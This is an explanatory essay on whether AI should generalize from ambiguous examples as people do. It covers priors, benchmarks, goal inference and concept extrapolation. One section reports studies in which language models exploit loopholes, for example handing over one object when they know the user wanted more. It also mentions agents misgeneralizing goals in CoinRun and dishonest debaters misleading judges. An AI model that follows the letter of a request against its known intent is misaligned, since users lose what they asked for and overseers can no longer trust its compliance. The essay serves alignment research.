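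Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) tried this with people in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*. They used drawings of eight kinds of amoeba, whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. A "species" was any set of four kinds. People saw two members of a species and chose which of the 15 species containing both was correct. The computer then drew two members of the chosen species to show in a later trial, so each person's choices formed chains of ten rounds.

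Of the 70 possible species, only six depend on a single feature, such as having a round nucleus. People's choices implied a prior of 0.687 for these six together, and the chains settled near that value wherever they started. When people saw three members instead of two, the estimate was 0.651. This agrees with older findings that people learn single-feature categories most easily.

The theory fit the chains almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997. But Griffiths and colleagues analysed only 69 of the 117 participants, because their model classified the others as answering at random. Some of those excluded may have been following a strategy that the model didn't cover.

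The method assumes that everyone in a chain has the same prior, which *When Extremists Win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) points out is often unreasonable. Someone who is certain of "red" will pass on "red" whatever she sees, while an undecided person mostly passes on what she received, so a few opinionated people could dominate a chain. Giving each person a separate chain avoids this, but the experimenter still has to decide how each guess generates new examples. *PriorProbe* (2026) warns that the estimate can be biased if the person assumes the examples are generated in a different way.

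Any learner that can guess a rule can take part in a chain. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran chains with GPT-4. For example, they told it a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and its answer, and asked again. After 12 rounds in each of 100 chains, the answers resembled human priors for lifespans, as did the answers for several other quantities with their own human priors. For causes and coin flips, they had to compare the results with human data by eye, because those data were available only as pictures.

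One of those results may not reflect a prior. GPT-4 saw the outcome of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and its prediction set the probability of heads for the next ten flips. When this was repeated, the chains ended up near all heads or all tails, as they had with people. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a learner with no prior would produce the same result. Suppose it sees 3 heads in ten flips and predicts 30 in 100. The next ten flips might yield 2 heads, so it predicts 20. Eventually ten flips will give no heads or ten heads, and from then on the chain can't change.

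Researchers can detect such a chain by varying its starting point. A chain that starts with 3 heads has a 30% chance of ending at all heads, and one that starts with 7 has a 70% chance. A true prior shouldn't depend on the starting point. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o mini's chains depended on where they started, while those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models did not. Every model passed the check when asked about lifespans. These models are old, but the same check applies to new ones and to people.

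### Finding both readings

A learner might also notice that the examples fit two rules and keep both in mind. Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* measures this ability using HappyFaces, a set of images of faces with a word written on each. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always have "SAD", so the labels could refer to the expression or to the text.

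The program also receives unlabelled images, including some where the expression and the text conflict, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". From these it has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text. A person who knows what the labels were for can choose between them by answering one question.

A program does better if it needs fewer mixed images. One score is the smallest share of mixed images with which both classifiers get more than 90% right. The other is average performance as the share of mixed images goes from 0 to 30%. When Aligned AI published the benchmark, it reported 92.5% correct with 10% mixed images, and an average of 0.903. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that learned only to read the words would average 75% by getting all the text and half the expressions right.

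HappyFaces tests whether a program can find both features that fit the labels, which a cue-conflict test doesn't measure. In a cue-conflict test, someone who is certain that the labels mean "smiling" and someone who only guessed it would give the same answer about a smiling face marked "SAD", but only the second would see a reason to ask. HappyFaces doesn't measure human-style generalization by itself, because it includes no human answers and treats both readings as equally good. The program's designers also know in advance that there are exactly two features to find, whereas people who watch someone put away a toy have to think of the alternatives themselves.

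### Making the comparison fair

Researchers first have to choose and state which group of people they will compare a model with. Children explore more than adults, and adults in different places can prefer different features, so a model may resemble one group and not another.

Disagreement among people also limits how closely any model can match them. In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, the average kappa between pairs of people was only 0.331. A network that reached 0.33 with a typical person would therefore be as consistent with people as they were with each other, so it would make no sense to demand a kappa of 1.

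Psychologists have published many experiments that use made-up words such as "dax" and "fep", and language models may have been trained on them. A model could then give the expected human answer without having the preference that the test is meant to reveal. For this reason, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) photographed a new set of toy shapes for *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*. A model could still recognize a well-known experimental design even if the pictures are new, so the stories and questions should be new as well.

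Models trained to imitate people need a stricter test, using problems left out of their training. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), researchers tuned a model on people's responses to rule-learning problems. They left out 20 of the 112 rules to see whether the model could predict people's responses to those as well.

The form of the examples also matters. Allen and colleagues gave models from three companies the same objects as photographs or as descriptions. In tasks with made-up category names, the models relied more on shape when they were given photographs. With descriptions, they tended to favour whichever feature came first, so "color red and shape cube" and "shape cube and color red" could lead to different choices. A person looking at a red cube doesn't see its features listed in an order. The text version of the experiments in *Centaur* codes each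 object as three digits, which gives shape, size and shading equal prominence, whereas people who see the actual objects may find one feature more striking.

People and models should also have the same instructions and the same chance to practise. In the Atari comparison, people had a chance to adjust to the altered games but the agents did not. Instructions can also have less effect than expected. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that GPT-3 had a strong bias toward sentiment over features such as punctuation, and that instructions could shift such biases but often failed to overcome the strongest ones.

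Forcing a choice can also hide a difference. When Allen and colleagues described three identical objects with a new name, the Claude and GPT models did not extend the name to anything that matched only in shape or only in colour. If the task had made them choose between the two, they would have seemed to prefer one.

Researchers can score a model's guess about a person's goal against what the person says they intended or against what people typically infer. If the woman with the toy says afterwards that she cared about the left-hand box, but 80% of people guessed "red", a model that guesses "left" does better by the first standard and worse by the second. A study can report both scores but shouldn't merge them, because a model could improve on one by getting worse on the other.

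### A study of goals

A study could deal with most of these problems by using short animations of people doing everyday things. Each of 20 scenes would confound a different pair of cues, such as an object and its place, or a result and the way someone brings it about. One scene might have five versions. In each, the woman puts the toy in the red box on the left three times, but the circumstances differ. The table gives the probability that a learner who starts with equal priors for "red", "left" and "red and left" would accept the red box on the right.

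| What the learner sees | Assumption about the examples | Predicted acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| only the red box on the left is within reach | weak sampling | 0.33 |
| all four kinds of box are within reach | strong sampling | 0.10 |
| all four are within reach, and she is teaching | pedagogical sampling | 0.01 |
| only the red box on the left is within reach, and she says no to a blue box on the left | weak sampling | 0.50 |
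| the same, and she also says no to a blue box on the right | weak sampling | 0.50 |

The prediction for teaching assumes that the teacher chooses each demonstration separately and that the learner does one round of reasoning about her. The last two versions correspond to Dasgupta and colleagues' zero-shot and partial-exposure conditions. Saying no to the blue box on the right doesn't help the learner choose among these three rules. A learner who then becomes less willing to use the red box on the right is either comparing boxes by overall similarity or considering other rules.

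Two thousand adults from several countries could take part, with 400 assigned to each version. Each person would see only one version, because the order of trials can change how people generalize. If each person watched 10 of the 20 scenes, every version of every scene would have 200 viewers. For each box, they would say whether she would use it, so someone who inferred "red and left" could reject both alternatives. Then they would say what else she might be trying to do, and whether they would want to ask her before putting the toy away themselves.

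Models would see the same animations and answer the same questions, in a fresh conversation each time. Another group of people and another set of model runs would get a written description instead, to show how much the format matters. The researchers would keep the scenes unpublished until testing ended.

The main score would be the average gap between the percentage of people and the percentage of model runs that accept each box. To estimate how small that gap could reasonably be, the researchers would split the human viewers of each version into two random groups of 100. The two groups would typically differ by chance by about 1 point where hardly anyone accepts the box and by 5 or 6 points where half of them do. A model that came this close to people would therefore match them as closely as the study could measure.

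In a second part, fifty people would each receive a card stating a goal, such as "use a red box", and would put away a toy in rooms with different arrangements of boxes. New viewers and the models would watch the recordings and name the goal. If half the people are told to use a red box and half to use a box on the left, and the only box within reach is both red and on the left, no viewer or model can expect to be right more than half the time. The researchers would therefore have to work out the best possible score for each room before using wrong answers to judge the viewers or models.

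Some participants would get the toy instead of a question, and some models would control a figure in the same simulated room. Comparing their actions with the answers of the participants and models who were questioned would show whether they adopt the goal they infer. This comparison needs a separate score.

How answers change between versions would be more informative than the answers to any single version. For example, a model might accept the red box on the right as often as people do when the woman had no alternative, but still accept it just as often when she had four boxes to choose from. It would then match people's initial preferences but not what they infer from her choice.

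## Is human-style generalization the right target for AI?

A model that did well in such a study would interpret ambiguous examples much as people do. Developers might want this because people supply most of the examples. Someone who shows a model what to do will probably stop giving examples once another person would understand. For a model with very different expectations, those examples may leave open rules that the person never thought to exclude.

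### Fewer examples and fewer surprises

In the toy case, one demonstration with the red box on the left leaves 8 of the 16 possible rules. A learner who considers all 8 equally likely has to ask about each of the other three kinds of box. A learner who expects the rule to be a list of required features (colour, place, both or neither) needs only two questions, one about a box that differs in colour and one about a box that differs in place. If boxes differed in six such ways, there would be 64 kinds of box, and the first learner would need 63 questions while the second would need six.

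The second learner saves this effort only if people have that kind of rule in mind. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that people learn from little data because evolution, experience or both have given them strong expectations about the physical world and each other. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The problems people set for machines are a tiny and unusual selection of these, so a learner benefits from expectations that fit that selection.

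Ilievski and colleagues think a model working with people needs to reach conclusions that fit human concepts, but doesn't need to reach them the way people do. This makes the target easier to test. But if only the answers match, there is less assurance that they will still match in untested situations, as the CoinRun agents illustrate.

Some evidence from image recognition suggests that human-like expectations make models more reliable. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) worked on *representational alignment*, which here means making a model treat things as similar when people do. They used a dataset in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. They adjusted a large vision model to match those choices, including how uncertain people were, and used it to judge many new sets of three.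 They then trained other vision models to reproduce its judgments. Before this training, one of these models grouped lizards with plants and fruits of similar colour, texture or background, but afterwards it grouped them with other animals.

The researchers also collected new judgments from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained models did so 66% to 69% of the time. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time.

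The retrained models also did better on tasks with known right answers. In one test, they were given a single labelled picture of each category, which is ambiguous because a picture of a lizard could stand for a species, a colour or animals in general. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that tend to fool image models.

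The human judgments may not account for all of these gains, because the retrained models also learned from a large model with its own knowledge. The method also ignored context, as Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses that problem for images. Context would matter even more for goals, because the meaning of a demonstration depends on which other boxes the woman could have used.

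### Shared mistakes

An obvious objection is that people make mistakes. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the ways human judges could mislead a model in training. It suggests studying remedies such as pooling several people's judgments, perhaps giving more weight to confident ones.

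Pooling several people's judgments works well for correcting individual mistakes. If five people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if the question is misleading and each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. A model trained on the majority's answers would then learn the shared mistake more thoroughly than most of the individuals had.

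Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that a technical system should always match people perfectly, because human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions. Ilievski and colleagues give stereotyping as an example of how people overgeneralize.

Whether a bias does harm depends partly on whether it concerns what people mean or what the world is like. English speakers expect a new word applied to a Dalmatian to mean "dog". Nothing about dogs makes that correct, but a listener who shares the expectation will usually understand the speaker. A stereotype about who makes a good engineer is a belief about the world, and it is no more accurate when other people share it.

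Useful human assumptions can be hard to separate from human biases. Suppose a manager marks three job applications as promising, and all three happen to come from men. A model that had absorbed people's stereotypes might infer that being a man is part of what the manager wants. Developers therefore have to decide which human tendencies a model should copy, and they can't settle this using only data about what people typically infer.

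A model that makes the same mistakes as people is also less useful for checking their work. If a person and a model each miss 10% of problems, both miss only 1% when their mistakes are independent, but 10% when they miss the same problems. Ilievski and colleagues want people and machines to share goals but bring different strengths, which suggests designing models to match people's goals but not their abilities. They also cite evidence that in many fields, people working with AI still do worse than the better of the two would alone.

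### When there is no human answer to match

Sometimes people have no settled answer for a model to copy. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. This worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart or replace it. A police robot with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for the deaths of patients who were about to recover.

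The features of death, like those of the toy, were confounded until medicine separated them. Franklin and colleagues think almost all human concepts refer to collections of correlated features like this, so new technology can separate the features of any of them. People extend such concepts by arguing about them, and parliaments and dictionaries record the results. A typical person's first reaction in 1900 would have been a poor guide to extending the concept of death.

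A model could instead try to match what people would conclude after learning the relevant facts. Researchers could test this on a small scale by asking people about an unfamiliar case, teaching them about it for a day and asking again. A model that predicted the second answers would be doing more than copying first impressions. But nobody can collect those second answers for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

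The difficulty is greater when the model knows more than its judges. UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell by reading it whether it will run. Researchers hope to break such problems into parts that people can judge, for instance by having two models argue over an answer. But in earlier experiments with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

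### When someone means something unusual

The typical interpretation can also be wrong about a particular person. Most people would guess that a woman cares about a box being red, when she actually cares about it being on the left because her dog can reach the box on the right. A friend who knows this will guess correctly. One can argue that a model should likewise start with ordinary human expectations and revise them as it learns about the person.

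*Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* makes an optimistic argument of this kind. A listener starts with a message's literal meaning and then considers why the speaker chose it. If the listener's model of the speaker is accurate enough, the argument goes, the listener can correct errors in its starting assumptions and work out what the speaker meant.

Whether AI should aim for human-style generalization depends largely on how closely its model of people must match them to be useful. Milli and Dragan's computer learners gained nothing from a model of how people teach, because real teachers didn't quite fit the model.

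### Doing what someone said and not what they wanted

Even a model that always worked out what people meant might not act on it, just as children often don't. Suppose a mother tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor, and comes back to find all the toys heaped on the bed, where the child can keep playing with them. The child probably understood what her mother meant.

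The story comes from Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*. They asked 260 parents in the United States about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents said that 60% of the children used loopholes like this or had in the past. For example, one child who had to "do some reading" read a sentence. The behavior usually began at 5 or 6, was most frequent at 7 or 8 and tapered off at 9 or 10.

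Parents may sometimes mistake an honest misunderstanding for a trick. Asking children to invent a loophole is a better test, because they must know what the adult wants and find another meaning that the words allow. BOLD describes a later experiment in which fifty children aged 5 to 9 had to help a child in a story be a little sneaky about a parent's request. The older children came up with more loopholes, and Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* reports that children could do this reliably by age 8.

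Loopholes appeal to people who don't want to obey but can't risk refusing. Bridgers and colleagues had 55 adults read stories in which a child obeyed, refused or found a loophole. The adults rated how much trouble they expected the child to get into on a scale from 0 to 3, and their ratings were about 0.65 points lower for loopholes than for refusals. They also expected the parent to be more amused by a loophole. Scientific American reports that in a later study of 108 children, 4-year-olds expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as refusing, while children aged 5 to 8 expected less.

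Adults use loopholes too. *Loopholes*, a 2025 paper, opens with an example from Russia in 1917, when officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march. The riders lined up their horses but sat still while the protesters ducked underneath. In three studies, the researchers found that loopholes are widespread, especially towards equals and superiors, and that people can distinguish them from both obedience and refusal. People expect them most when two people's goals conflict and refusing would have bad consequences. Like the studies with parents and stories, these mostly record what people report and predict, rather than what they do in front of an experimenter.

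Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested language models in similar situations. Each model had a supply of an object, such as gold rings, and instructions to keep as many as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. In a separate multiple-choice test, the same model always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

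Several other models, including GPT-4o, usually gave more than one object. In a card game with an ambiguous scoring rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most often, but far from every time. To check that a model wasn't reading the rule the same way regardless of the score, Choi and colleagues also swapped the scores so that the other reading earned more points.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier. The experimenters created the conflict by telling the models to keep the objects or win points, so the results don't show that the models had a hidden goal of their own. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues warn against assuming that a machine exploits a loophole the way a person does. But the experiment with the rings shows that a model can identify what a user wants and still do something else, so asking models only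 what someone meant would not reveal the problem.

Training a model to copy people more closely wouldn't necessarily stop it from using loopholes, because people use them too. It could learn both to understand requests and to get around them. Developers would need the model to understand requests as people do but be more willing than a reluctant child to carry them out.

### Keeping more than one goal open

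Another possible target is the intention a person states, however unusual. But that person has to be available and to have thought about the case in question. Before transplants existed, for example, someone who defined death as the heart stopping had stated an intention that didn't cover transplants.

A more cautious learner could look for an action that is acceptable under every plausible goal. If the red box on the left is available, the learner can keep using it without finding out why the woman uses it. This fails when the only boxes are a red one on the right and a blue one on the left, because neither is acceptable under both "red" and "left".

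Armstrong and colleagues tried something similar in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. Their approach is *concept extrapolation*, which Franklin and colleagues define as safely extending a concept or goal from a narrow training context to a wider one. The agent explored 50 new levels, with the coin in random places, without any information about reward. An algorithm called ACE compared what the agent saw with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from its training and produced two hypotheses, that the reward was for reaching the right-hand end or that it was for getting the coin.

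A "prudent" version of the agent then pursued the average of the two, while the other version pursued the one a person had picked.

| How the agent chose what to do | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| moved or jumped right at random | 55.50% |
| ordinary training | 59.13% |
| pursued both possible goals | 65.42% |
| pursued the goal a person had picked | 71.70% |

The prudent agent improved on random rightward movement by about three-fifths as much as the agent with a human answer did. But this was an easy case for prudence because the two goals rarely conflict. An agent can get the coin and then carry on to the end of the level. The test also used a single game with only two hypotheses to find, and ACE is proprietary. Even with the right goal, the agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, perhaps because it still couldn't get past every obstacle.

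Maximizing the average result across possible goals is also different from acting acceptably under every goal. Suppose one action is worth 10 points if the first goal is right and −2 if the second is, while another action is worth 3 points either way. The first action has the higher average, 4 points to 3, but it does harm if the second goal is right. To avoid harm under either goal, a learner would have to choose the second action and give up one point of expected benefit.

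### When is it worth asking?

Asking the person one question raised the agent's success by about 6 points over prudence alone. But in everyday use, nearly every request has some ambiguity, and a model that asked about all of it would be exhausting to work with.

A simple rule weighs the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *c* the cost of asking. If an answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

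$$(1 - p)\,L > c$$

Suppose it takes a minute to move a toy out of the wrong box and 10 seconds to answer a question. If the model is 90% sure of the right box, guessing wastes 6 seconds on average, so it should just put the toy away. If it is 50% sure, guessing wastes 30 seconds on average, so it should ask. If a mistake would delete ten hours of work, guessing wastes 6 minutes on average even when the model is 99% sure, so a 10-second question is well worth asking. A cautious action that is fine under every goal can be better still if it wastes less time than asking.

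The rule is only as good as the model's estimate of *p*. A model that considers only one goal will treat it as certain and never produce a clarifying question, like the adults who were sure that the rule behind 2, 4, 6 was "up by two". Human-style generalization could help if it reproduces people's uncertainty as well as their answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the time people took to pick the odd picture out as a proxy for their uncertainty. For pictures from broadly different categories, the correlations between the models' uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51 after retraining. If something similar held for goals, a model would tend to be uncertain about requests that people find ambiguous, but it would still be as confident as people are when they overlook an alternative.

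### Who is working on this

UK AISI's agenda is mostly about the quality of human judgments. Besides pooling, it covers whether raters judge better after discussing their views or taking more time, and whether they rely too much or too little on AI help. It also covers whether people who can question an expert model choose questions that reveal whether its answers are right. This last topic is similar to the research on children and confounded toys, except that the model can answer questions.

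*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) proposed a half-day workshop for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting. The first of the workshop's four questions is what the target of alignment should be, given that human values depend on context, differ between people and cultures, and change over time. The others are how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how talking to AI changes people's values, and what human feedback measures.

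The question about changing values raises a difficulty for any attempt to match people. If people get used to how models interpret their examples, they may start choosing examples to suit the models. Models and people would then agree more often, even though the models had not become more human-like. Developers' methods may also be moving models away from human behavior. A talk by Marcel Binz planned for the workshop is titled "Post-training makes language models less human-like".
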